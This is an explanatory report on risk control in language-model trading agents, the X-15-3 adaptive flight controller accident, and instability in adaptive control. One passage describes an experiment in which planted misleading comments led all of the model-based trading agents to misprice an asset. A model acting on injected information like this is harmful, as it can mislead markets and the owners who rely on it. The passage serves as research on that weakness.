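Aave's automated risk settings follow formulas, so people can work out in advance what the software should do when conditions change. A trading agent built on a language model usually has no such formula. At each decision, a program gives the model a prompt containing prices, news and the current portfolio, then sends the model's buy and sell choices to a broker or a simulator. Unless the builder adds a rule for how much risk to take, the amount depends on the model's training, the wording of the prompt and the data in it.

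Early language-model trading agents performed poorly in both rising and falling markets. Newer ones still miss much of the gain when markets rise. In falling markets, they hold smaller positions than the early results suggested, but they tend to be slow to sell and even slower to buy back.

### The FINSABER tests

Many studies of these agents covered only a few months and a handful of famous stocks. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built FINSABER, a longer test that runs from 2004 to the start of 2024. It draws on the historical members of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock exchange. Each year a selection rule picks a few stocks, for example five at random or those with the largest recent gains. Each strategy then decides every day whether to buy, sell or hold each stock. Over the whole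 period, each rule picked between 63 and 91 stocks.

Li and colleagues tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They compared the agents with buying and holding, rules based on price patterns, statistical forecasts and reinforcement-learning algorithms. They classed a calendar year as a bull year if the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, a bear year if it fell by at least 20%, and a sideways year otherwise.

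| Strategy | Average Sharpe ratio in bull years | Average Sharpe ratio in bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

FinAgent outperformed FinMem by 0.31 in bull years and 0.59 in bear years, but trailed buy-and-hold in both. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in bull years and too aggressive in bear years.

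The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. In some rising years FinAgent barely traded, although its configuration described it as an "aggressive_trader". But no other active strategy beat buying and holding in bull years either, and FinMem lost some of its return to commissions, which were five to nine times FinAgent's.

The claim that the agents trade too aggressively in falling markets rests on very little evidence. Only 2008 counts as a bear year, as 2022 narrowly missed the definition. The Sharpe ratio is also a poor measure of aggression when returns are negative. An agent that loses 10% with a volatility of 10% scores −1, while one that loses 30% with a volatility of 75% scores −0.4, so the agent that took more risk and lost more gets the better score. Drawdown, the fall from a previous peak, is more informative. FinMem's drawdown on the shares of Deere,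 a machinery maker, approached 75% in 2008, against about 50% for the S&P 500. A fairer comparison would be with holding Deere, since a single stock usually falls further than an index in a crash. The evidence of aggression is weak for FinAgent, whose Sharpe ratio in the bear year was only 0.10 below that of buying and holding.

### Tests with newer models

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test from August and September 2025 that combined four agent designs with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the 20 combinations made one decision a day on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. Tesla rose by 46.9%, with a maximum drawdown of 6.3%. The best combination earned 40.8% trading it, with a drawdown of 4.4%, and the worst lost 38.7%. BioMarin, a drug company, fell by 6.9%, and 16 of the 20 combinations did better than holding it.

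Qian and colleagues say that the agents consistently beat buying and holding, but none did so on Tesla, which rose the most. The BioMarin result does not suggest that the agents were reckless in a falling market, though it covers only one stock over two months. The agents could also bet on prices falling, which FINSABER did not allow. Because they could only buy, sell or hold, the test could not show whether they would have chosen smaller positions as risk grew.

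*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports a test from November 2026 in which six models managed a simulated account. The account could hold up to ten of 56 large US stocks, with the rest in cash earning interest. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The prompt included an assessment of market conditions but prescribed no trading style. The table gives results from runs that hid company names and dates. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

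| Period | SPY's return | SPY's maximum drawdown | Models' average returns | Average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to 11 November 2026, a rally | +12.1% | 8.9% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% |
| 2022, a slow fall | −18.6% | 24.5% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% |
| 2020, a crash and rebound | +17.2% | 33.7% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% |

The agents were again too cautious to keep up with the rising market. But all six models lost less than SPY in 2022, mainly because they held so much cash. Some of that caution was a response to the fall, but most of the protection came from cash they also held in good times. An investor who always kept 57% in SPY, the agents' average share in the 2026 rally, would have lost about 11% in 2022 before interest, and one who always kept 44% would have lost about 8%.

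In 2020 the agents did adjust, but at the wrong times. When the market peaked on 19 February, they held an average of 69% of their money in stocks. By 23 March, when prices bottomed out, that share had dropped to 14%. By the end of June it had risen to only 42%, although prices had recovered most of their losses. Selling limited the agents' losses during the crash but left them with little stock for the recovery, much as happened to the volatility-scaling funds in August 2007. A simple trend-following rule earned 67.4% that year, more than any model, though it benefited from trading stocks that were chosen because they are large today.

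Newer tests confirm that language-model trading agents are too cautious in rising markets, but not that they are too aggressive in falling ones. Better models may not be the reason, since Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model in Wang's test, lost only 1.6% in 2022. Wang's agents also managed a whole portfolio with cash, while the FINSABER agents traded stocks one at a time, and the two studies covered different bear markets.

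### Short tests and remembered markets

Pairs of Wang's runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run is hardly enough to rank them. In an earlier example, FinMem reportedly gained 23% on Microsoft over six months but lost 22% in another published test that ran two months longer.

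Language models may also have been trained on text about the period in which they are trading. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training data ended. Li and colleagues argue that such memories can only have improved the results of the FINSABER agents, which did badly anyway. The problem is more serious for the newer agents, because remembering 2022 could make an agent cautious in a way that looks like good risk control. Hiding names and dates reduces this danger but does not rule it out. In Wang's test, showing GPT-5.6 Luna the real names did not improve its forecasts.

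Many studies of trading systems do not report basic safeguards. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested complete trading systems. Only 50 reported splitting their data properly by time, and only 47 counted trading costs.

### Where the risk level comes from

When nobody sets a risk level, it can change for reasons unrelated to the owner's wishes or the state of the market. In Wang's test, showing agents the real names and dates raised their market beta (the average move in the portfolio for each 1% move in the market) by 0.21. Removing the news from the prompt made GPT-5.6 Luna hold 13.9 percentage points more of its money in stocks and Gemini 3.5 Flash 6.4 points less.

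Replacing the model can have a larger effect. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) had various models trade Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024. Large models such as GPT-5 and Grok-4 earned about 30% on average, with maximum drawdowns of about 12%. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, earned less than 4%, with drawdowns below 2.5%. An owner who switches to a cheaper model may therefore unknowingly change how much risk the agent takes.

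Some commercial systems let users choose a risk level, which then stays fixed. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied several hundred agents that traded cryptocurrency futures for their users from June 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Users set a risk slider from 1 to 5. The researchers sorted 6,400 positions closed by late July into six groups by the market's recent volatility. Median leverage was 5x in every group, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest.

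At 5x leverage, a typical hourly price move changed the money behind a position by about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.8% in the most volatile. The share of positions that ended in forced liquidation rose from 0.7% to 4.3%, in a simulator that liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have. This repeats the fixed position in the report's first example, though these agents saw fresh market data at every decision.

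### When many agents use similar models

An agent can control its own risk well and still add to the market's risk if many others make the same mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. If these leftover parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then for N agents

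variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With 100 agents, the measured correlation gives a variance of about 0.010, nearly 50 times the 0.0002 expected if the agents were independent. The correlation was stronger between more capable models, even when different companies had made them. That trend is less certain than the paper's statistical tests imply, because it is based on 21 overlapping pairs drawn from only seven models.

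The researchers then simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Greater capability did not reduce the error further. The average error was 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, and 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded more aggressively when the price differed from the true value.

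The benefit disappeared when all the agents received the same wrong information. In every round, they read eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only these agents, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction, down from 100% when the comments were neutral.

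Whether shared models help or endanger a market depends on whether their common information is right. The experiment supports this more strongly than the claim that better models are riskier, because every simulated market contained copies of one model and the comments told agents which estimate to use, whereas real traders read conflicting sources. The mechanism resembles the crowding among hedge funds in 2007, except that the agents share a mistaken belief and do not need to hold the same positions beforehand.

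### Rules in the prompt, risk modules and outside limits

The simplest control is a rule written into the prompt. In Wang's test, a rule asking for at least 30% cash in uncertain or dangerous markets reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks in all six comparisons, by 30.3 percentage points on average, and its maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. Wang takes this as evidence that agents carry out rules reliably, but the result supports this only for the direction of the change. GPT-5.6 Luna cut its stocks by more than the rule required. Even an agent with all its money in stocks would have had to move only 30 points into cash, and only in uncertain or dangerous markets.

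A prompt that makes the model think about risk has less effect than one that tells it what to do. Barton and colleagues found that agents that calculated how far the price could move before liquidation took positions as large as other agents did. Of these agents' positions, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% for the other agents. The calculation probably did not cause the higher liquidation rate, since agents planning aggressive trades were more likely to do the calculation, but it did not restrain them either.

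A second option is a separate risk module, which estimates risk or reviews the trader's proposal. *To Trade or Not to Trade* (2025) uses language models to help build a statistical model of market risk for the trading agent, and reports a considerable improvement over buying and holding. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, however, added a risk manager after the trader and found no systematic benefit, because the risk manager mostly repeated the trader's reasoning. In Qian and colleagues' live test, two designs with risk managers lost 38.7% and 29.2% on Tesla.

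Adjusting the share of cash to a model's view of the market may add little over keeping it constant. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) replayed their trading system with a constant cash share and got about the same return as with the adjusted one. Their practice account earned 34.5% from March to August 2026, against 14.4% for SPY, but had a larger drawdown. The account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its return is not evidence of a language model's skill.

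Giving the agent basic facts about itself does seem to help. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of options trading, removing the agent's current positions from the prompt roughly tripled its average maximum drawdown.

The third option is a limit the model cannot override, enforced by ordinary code between the model and the broker. For Barton and colleagues' agents, the code could have divided leverage by volatility, as the trading program in the first example does. If it had allowed a leverage of 5 in the calmest markets, it would have allowed about 0.9 in the wildest. Such a rule re-estimates risk, so it also needs a fixed cap for quiet markets that are about to turn volatile.

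Most of the evidence for placing risk limits outside the language model comes from simulations. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market with 400 agents that sell when prices fall. The agents deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, and automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed that effect. The type of limit matters because a stop-loss adds a sale to a falling market, while a cap on position size only blocks orders. Wang and Saxena also examined the published code of seven trading agents and found that none had a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model.

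Tests on real prices give some support for a simple cap on how much each trade may commit. When Li, Gonsalves and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4 commit only part of their money, the average drawdown fell from 12.1% to 5.0%, and the return fell from 29.6% to 12.5%. The cap let the owner, rather than the model, decide how much to risk, but it did not make the agents better traders, since the return per point of drawdown hardly changed.

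## The X-15 and its self-adjusting flight controller

A rule that divides leverage by volatility, like the one suggested above for cryptocurrency agents, works only while measured volatility is a good guide to risk. Engineers met a similar problem in the 1960s with the X-15, a rocket aircraft that made 199 research flights between 1959 and 1968. Two of the three X-15s had flight controllers with fixed settings. The third, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96, which changed its own settings in flight. The X-15 pilot Dana (1992) recalls in *The X-15 Airplane* that engineers installed it while rebuilding the aircraft after an engine run on the ground damaged it. On 15 November 1967, on its 65th flight, the X-15-3 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

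### Feedback gain in thin and thick air

A bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The X-15's engine burned for less than 90 seconds, and the aircraft then coasted upwards, once as high as 354,200 feet, before gliding back to land. Throughout the flight, a controller damped unwanted rotation. When the nose swung up or down, a sensor measured the speed of the swing and the controller moved the tail surfaces to oppose it.

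The gain is the amount of tail movement for each unit of rotation. With a gain of 0.5, a swing of 2 degrees per second moves the tail by 1 degree. What that does to the aircraft depends on the air:

strength of the correction = gain × control effectiveness

Control effectiveness is how strongly the aircraft responds to each degree of tail movement, and it is low in thin air. If it falls to a fifth of its former value, the gain must be five times as large to produce the same correction.

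A gain that high becomes dangerous when the aircraft returns to thick air. The tail takes time to move, so a strong correction arrives late and pushes the nose past its target, which triggers another late correction the other way. Above a critical gain, these swings grow instead of dying out. On the X-15, the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot, so no single gain was ideal for a whole flight. Pilots of the two fixed-gain aircraft could choose between preset gains.

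### How the MH-96 chose its gain

The MH-96 found the critical gain by approaching it, as described in NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). A filter passed only oscillations near the frequency at which the control loop would start to shake if the gain were too high. The controller then compared their size with a fixed reference level:

- If the oscillations were smaller than the reference level, it raised the gain.
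- If they were larger, it lowered the gain.

The gain therefore rose as the air thinned and fell as it thickened. The controller worked without measuring the air, and its designers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely.

Much of the system stayed fixed, including the monitored frequency band, the reference level, the highest and lowest gains, and the response the controller aimed for when the pilot moved the stick. Fixed-gain channels ran in parallel with the adjustable ones and kept the total gain from falling too low if the adjustable part failed.

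### What pilots thought of it

Pilots rated the two kinds of controller about equally in most phases of flight. The MH-96 did better where air pressure was low, especially during re-entry, when its higher gain damped oscillations before the heavy deceleration began.

NASA attributes the similar ratings elsewhere to the damping ratio, which measures how fast oscillations die out. The MH-96 held it at about 0.5, while the fixed-gain system let it vary but kept it above 0.3 at reasonable air pressures. At a ratio of 0.3, each swing is about 37% as large as the previous one, and at 0.5 about 16%, but pilots could hardly tell the difference.

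One pilot called the X-15-3 "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. Of the advantages the pilot listed, only the stronger damping during re-entry came directly from the self-adjusting gain. The X-15-3 also had an autopilot that could hold its attitude and a single stick that controlled both the tail and the small thrusters used in thin air, so the pilot's assessment does not isolate the effect of the changing gain.

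Thompson, who had flown the X-15, and Welsh were less impressed. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, they concluded that adaptive systems had not substantially improved handling and that fixed gains had been satisfactory beyond Mach 6, six times the speed of sound. They suggested that if one fixed gain was not enough, designers could switch between several.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

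Most of the times in this table come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr, and most of the later altitudes come from Thompson and Welsh.

| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | At about 90,000 feet, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbs the electrical system. The noise lasts until 3:46. |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. |
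| 1:27 | He switches his main attitude display to a mode meant for precise tracking. |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, banks further than planned, and the nose begins to drift to the right. |
| 2:21 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have switched off. He restarts them within about five seconds. |
| About 2:45 | The aircraft reaches its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. |
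| 2:58 | Adams takes direct control of the thrusters with a separate left-hand stick. |
| 3:32 | He says the aircraft seems "squirrelly". |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin. The aircraft had turned 90 degrees to its flight path. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and enters an upside-down dive. |
| 4:30 | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at their maximum speed. |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up, at 60,000 to 65,000 feet. |

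Some of the electrical noise fell within the monitored frequency band and lowered the gain. In the atmosphere this would have mattered little, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control the thrusters, switching them on when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and off when it fell below 60%. This usually worked because a high gain normally meant thin air, where the pilot needed thrusters. On this flight the noise kept the gain low, and the thrusters were off for most of the time the aircraft was above the atmosphere.

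Adams had no indicator showing that the thrusters were off. The tail still worked when they first switched off, and according to Thompson and Welsh, the thrusters happened to have just come back on each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre. During development, engineers had dealt with a milder version of this problem, in which sharp stick movements briefly lowered the gain and switched off the thrusters. They filtered out much of the effect of those movements and made the switch tolerate short dips in gain, but the noise on this flight lasted 2 minutes and 46 seconds.

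The opposite error occurred during the spin, when the gain rose to its maximum. Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation drove the controller's electrical signals to their limits, which hid the small oscillations that would normally have lowered the gain. When the aircraft came out of the spin into thickening air, the gain was far too high, and the tail went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of constant size. The surfaces swung through 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second, completing a full cycle about every 1.5 seconds. The controller should then have cut the gain, but the oversized signals still prevented it. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

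The MH-96 handled the changes it was designed for. In a simulator, it kept the X-15 flyable even when NASA altered the aircraft's stability so much that no pilot could have flown it unaided. But when something other than air density changed the signal it monitored, its rule moved the gain in the wrong direction. An opponent able to add a signal in the same frequency band could have lowered the gain deliberately, just as someone keeping prices artificially quiet could make a trading program increase its position.

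The limits on the gain did not help because they had been chosen for other purposes. The minimum was enough to steady the aircraft in the atmosphere but too low to keep the thrusters on, and the maximum suited thin air but was unsafe in the dive. Engineers already knew that the system could become unstable at high gain. This instability had caused a brief loss of roll control in flight, which NASA traced to a pitch gain far above the critical value.

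### Blaming the pilot, the displays or the controller

The official accident board judged that Adams had confused the indications of roll and yaw (rotation to the left or right) and had turned the aircraft sideways by mistake. It suggested that he might have misread the display, been distracted or had vertigo. According to NASA's history of the accident, the board's two recommendations were to put a heading indicator in the control room and to screen pilots for vertigo, neither of which concerned the MH-96.

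Barshi and colleagues re-examined the board's evidence and put more weight on what happened before Adams took direct control of the thrusters. By then he had flown for about two minutes with noisy electronics and unreliable control. The people on the ground had also seen signs of trouble, yet they told him at 2:54 that his heading was going in the right direction and at 3:18 that he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had ended the mission early.

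The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Barshi and colleagues agree that Adams probably responded to the display as if it were in its other mode. They found no evidence that he was disoriented during the climb or the experiments, but he could have become disoriented later. His mistake explains the aircraft's sideways turn better than the gain does. Still, Thompson and Welsh note that the automatic thrusters would have resisted the turn if they had been on.

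The controller was more to blame for the breakup. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from the limit cycle, which Adams could probably have prevented by disengaging the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to. Thompson and Welsh also point to the slow tail actuators and the shared surfaces for pitch and roll, but they still hold the adaptive feature partly responsible because it was meant to work despite such imperfections.

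It is unclear whether a fixed-gain X-15 would have survived. The noise would not have changed its gain or switched off its thrusters, but Adams could still have misread the display. Five months earlier, one of the fixed-gain aircraft had lost all electrical power at 100,000 feet. Dana describes how its pilot, William Knight, restored part of the hydraulic system, steered with the thrusters and landed safely. Knight's lucky escape is weak evidence that a fixed-gain aircraft would have survived Adams's flight, particularly because Knight stayed below 180,000 feet. But a total failure is obvious to the pilot, whereas the X-15-3 lost its automatic thrusters without warning.

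### Rebuilding the accident in a simulation

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller could have saved the aircraft. They simulated the aircraft moving in three directions and rotating about three axes, using aerodynamic data from flights, wind tunnels and theory. They added a reconstruction of the MH-96 and replaced the pilot with a simple program that followed a planned altitude and speed. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) details the reconstructed gain rule, which cuts the gain quickly and raises it slowly.

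Without a fault, the simulated aircraft's altitude differed from the plan by no more than about 1% of the peak altitude. The researchers then modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The heading drifted and stayed around 15 degrees near peak altitude, as they say it did on the real flight. The aircraft then left its planned path and went into a spinning dive, and the gain system developed a limit cycle.

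The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery to the pilot's special techniques, which their controller could not imitate. They also warn that the model probably becomes inaccurate soon after the dive begins, when the limit cycle appears.

The assumed fault is a more serious problem. The simulation assumes that a tail surface lost most of its effect, whereas Thompson and Welsh describe noise that lowered the gain and switched off the thrusters, which the model doesn't include. Dydek and colleagues write that they worked from radio transcripts because recorded data from the flight were not available, but Thompson and Welsh had published some in 1970, including a trace of the pitch gain. The simulation therefore shows one way an X-15 with an MH-96 could have crashed, but it is weak evidence about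 the cause of this crash.

### The redesigned controller

The replacement controller starts with gains calculated in advance for ten points along the planned flight. An adaptive part then adds a correction:

tail and rudder command = command from the preset gains + adaptive correction

The controller computes the correction by comparing the aircraft's motion with that of an undamaged aircraft flying on the preset gains. It subtracts the part of the difference caused by a control surface reaching its limit, since no change in the correction could remove that part. It also bounds the size of the adaptive parameters. The MH-96 had no comparable way to account for surfaces at their limits.

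With the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft completed its flight almost as well as an undamaged one, though its control surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits. Dydek and colleagues conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller, but their test cannot support that claim. They designed the controller for surfaces that lose effectiveness or reach their limits, then tested it on a surface that had lost effectiveness. They did not test it with electrical noise, thrusters that switch off unexpectedly, or a pilot who misreads a display.

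The new design has a mathematical proof of stability, which the MH-96 lacked. Such a proof covers only the kinds of uncertainty its assumptions allow. The control engineer Charles Rohrs and colleagues had shown this with earlier adaptive controllers that also had proofs.

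## Rohrs's counterexample and the limits later put on adaptation

The stability proofs of the late 1970s assumed that the designer of an adaptive controller knew the structure of the plant (the machine or process under control), but not its exact parameter values. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed that a brief lag missing from the design model could make such a controller unstable. Their example became a standard test for adaptive control, and most of the later fixes limit what the controller can update.

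### Model-reference adaptive control

In model-reference adaptive control (MRAC), the designer describes the behaviour she wants with a simple reference model, and the controller adjusts its own gains until the plant behaves the same way. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, used one of the simplest loops of this kind. Here r is the command, u the control signal and y the output:

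- Plant, as the designer sees it: dy/dt = −y + 2u
- Reference model: dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r
- Controller: u = K_r × r − K_y × y
- Error: e = y_m − y
- Update rule: dK_r/dt = γ × r × e, and dK_y/dt = −γ × y × e

The constant γ sets how fast the gains move. (The paper writes K_y with the opposite sign.) If the command and output are positive and the output is too low, the error is positive, so K_r rises and K_y falls. Both changes raise the output. With K_r = 1.5 and K_y = 1, the plant would match the model exactly, but the controller has to find its gains from the data, while the reference model and γ stay fixed.

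The proofs that the error in this loop shrinks to zero assume what the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls the ideal case, in which the designer knows the plant's delay, an upper limit on its complexity, and whether a positive control signal pushes the output up or down. Real machines also have fast dynamics that the designer's model leaves out, such as the short time an actuator takes to respond.

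### The counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues added such a lag to the plant:

y = 2 ÷ (s + 1) × 229 ÷ (s² + 30s + 229) × u

The symbol s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The factor 2 ÷ (s + 1) is the designer's model of the plant, and the other factor is the lag she left out. The lag's effects die away to about 5% within a third of a second, so it looks harmless. The simulations started from K_r = 1.14 and K_y = 0.65, with γ = 1.

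| Command r | Disturbance added to the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 80 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable within about 10 minutes |
| 0 | 3, constant | Unstable within about 20 minutes |

A controller with fixed gains would have survived all five tests. With the lag included, the loop's behaviour depends on the roots of

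s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K_y = 0

and a standard stability test requires 31 × 259 to exceed 229 + 458K_y. Any fixed K_y from zero up to about 17 is therefore stable, and both the starting value of 0.65 and the ideal value of 1 are far below that limit. The stability of a fixed linear loop also doesn't depend on the command or the disturbance. With the starting gains frozen, the command at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second) would make the output swing by 0.13 in each direction and do nothing worse.

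### How the gains drift

At 16.1 radians per second, the output lags the command by half a cycle, so it moves down when the command moves up. A higher K_r makes the output swing further in the wrong direction, so the error grows and the update rule raises K_r again. From the starting gains, K_r climbs by about 0.18 a second, then faster as the swings grow. The gains settled at 8 radians per second, where the lag is only 133 degrees according to an earlier report with the same title by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983).

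Disturbances cause a slower failure that does not depend on their frequency. The case with a command of zero and a constant disturbance of 3 is the easiest to calculate. The reference model's output is zero, so the error is simply minus the measured output, and the update rule becomes

dK_y/dt = γ × (measured output)²

A square is never negative, so K_y can only rise. Feedback shrinks the measured output to 3 ÷ (1 + 2K_y) but never to zero. If the output keeps pace with the slowly changing gain, the result is roughly this:

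| Time | K_y | Measured output (ideally zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 10 seconds | 3.6 | 0.37 |
| 100 seconds | 8.3 | 0.17 |
| 400 seconds | 13.4 | 0.11 |
| 790 seconds | 17.0 | 0.09, then growing oscillation |

Anyone watching only the output would see 13 minutes of steady improvement before the loop failed. Engineers call this slow movement parameter drift.

A sinusoidal disturbance has a similar effect because it appears in both the output and the error. The product of two sinusoids of the same frequency usually has a nonzero average, and the update rule keeps adding that average to the gain. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. Halving the disturbance therefore makes the loop last four times as long, but the loop still fails if the disturbance persists. An opponent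 who could keep adding a small sinusoidal signal to a sensor could eventually destabilize the loop.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded in 1983 that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. But in their 1985 version, they allowed for such algorithms where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

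### Data that cannot settle the gains

The control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. A constant command carries enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. For a constant command, the output settles at the right level whenever

K_r = K_y + 0.5

The ideal gains of 1.5 and 1 satisfy this equation. So do 10.5 and 10, as well as 20.5 and 20, although the last pair makes the loop unstable. As long as the command stays constant, the data fit all of these pairs equally well, and a small disturbance can push the gains along the line until they pass the limit of 17. Volatility models had a similar problem under the Swiss franc's floor, because a price that hardly moves gives little evidence of how far it could jump.

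The remedy is persistent excitation, which means that the signals keep varying enough to determine every parameter. For this loop, there must be a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every a and b with a² + b² = 1 and for every window of length T,

the integral of (a × r + b × y)² over the window ≥ α

If r and y both stay at 2, r − y is always zero and the condition fails, so the controller cannot detect that both gains have risen by the same amount. A sinusoidal command can determine two parameters. According to Åström, the unmodelled lag then causes no trouble if the frequency is low enough and the signal is large enough to outweigh noise and high-frequency inputs.

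Excitation requires the agent to disturb its own work to keep learning. An autopilot would have to keep swinging the aircraft, and a trading program would have to place trades just to measure how prices respond. The excitation must also be of the right kind, since the command at 16.1 radians per second counts as exciting by the usual definition but made the loop unstable. Rohrs and colleagues accept that suitable excitation can make an adaptive loop stable, but warn that the loop may then tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

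If nobody can guarantee a suitable command, Åström suggests monitoring the excitation and, when it is too low, either adding a test signal or switching off adaptation. He sums this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". An agent following this advice keeps its old setting during uninformative periods instead of treating the lack of variation as evidence that conditions have changed.

Åström's explanation is compatible with the one Rohrs and colleagues gave. Åström shows why nothing keeps the gains from drifting, and Rohrs and colleagues show what makes them drift and why the loop eventually fails. In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) call the Rohrs explanation incomplete but agree that the algorithms of the time could not guarantee robustness. They add that nobody can verify in advance that the signals will be exciting enough.

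### Bursting in an aircraft's controller

Without enough excitation, an adaptive loop can also fail in bursts. The estimates drift during a long quiet period until the loop becomes unstable and starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, the estimates return to sensible values, and another quiet period begins.

Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, recreated the counterexample with a small unmanned aircraft and saw a burst. They added an MRAC controller that adjusted the turn-rate commands sent to a commercial autopilot, and inserted an artificial lag into the response. In a simulation that included the real flight hardware, the controller followed slow commands well. When the command frequency rose to 1 radian per second, the controller behaved normally for a while, then commanded turn rates of up to 100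 degrees per second for about 20 seconds. One of its parameters then jumped to a new value, and good tracking resumed. The researchers think that only the autopilot's built-in limits on commands would have saved a real aircraft. At 1.6 radians per second, where the combined lag was half a cycle, the parameters drifted until the loop became permanently unstable.

In another simulation, they modeled a flexible airframe and added a disturbance to the feedback signal. The MRAC controller oscillated for ten seconds and then recovered. When they removed the disturbance and later applied it again, the parameters drifted immediately and the loop became unstable. The controller's gains had presumably changed between the two disturbances, whereas a fixed controller would have had the same gains both times. A test of an adaptive agent therefore covers only the agent's state at the time of the test.

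### Six limits on updating

The next table compares six common repairs under the constant disturbance of 3, using the same approximation as before. "Usual update" means the MRAC rule.

| Limit | Rule | Final K_y | Remaining output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | No update while the error is below 0.2 | 7.0 | 0.20 |
| Leakage | dK_y/dt = usual update − 0.075 × K_y | 2.8 | 0.46 |
| Projection | Usual update, but K_y may not exceed 5 | 5.0 | 0.27 |
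| Normalisation | Usual update ÷ (1 + r² + y²) | Unstable after about 810 seconds | – |
| Slow adaptation | γ = 0.1 instead of 1 | Unstable after about 2.2 hours | – |
| Switching | Choose between K_y = 0.65 and K_y = 5 | 0.65 or 5 | 1.30 or 0.27 |

A dead zone stops the controller from adjusting to errors that could be noise, but the designer must know roughly how large the noise can get. If the disturbance were 10 instead of 3, the error would still be 0.29 when K_y reached 17, so the dead zone would never stop the updates, and the loop would fail after about 70 seconds.

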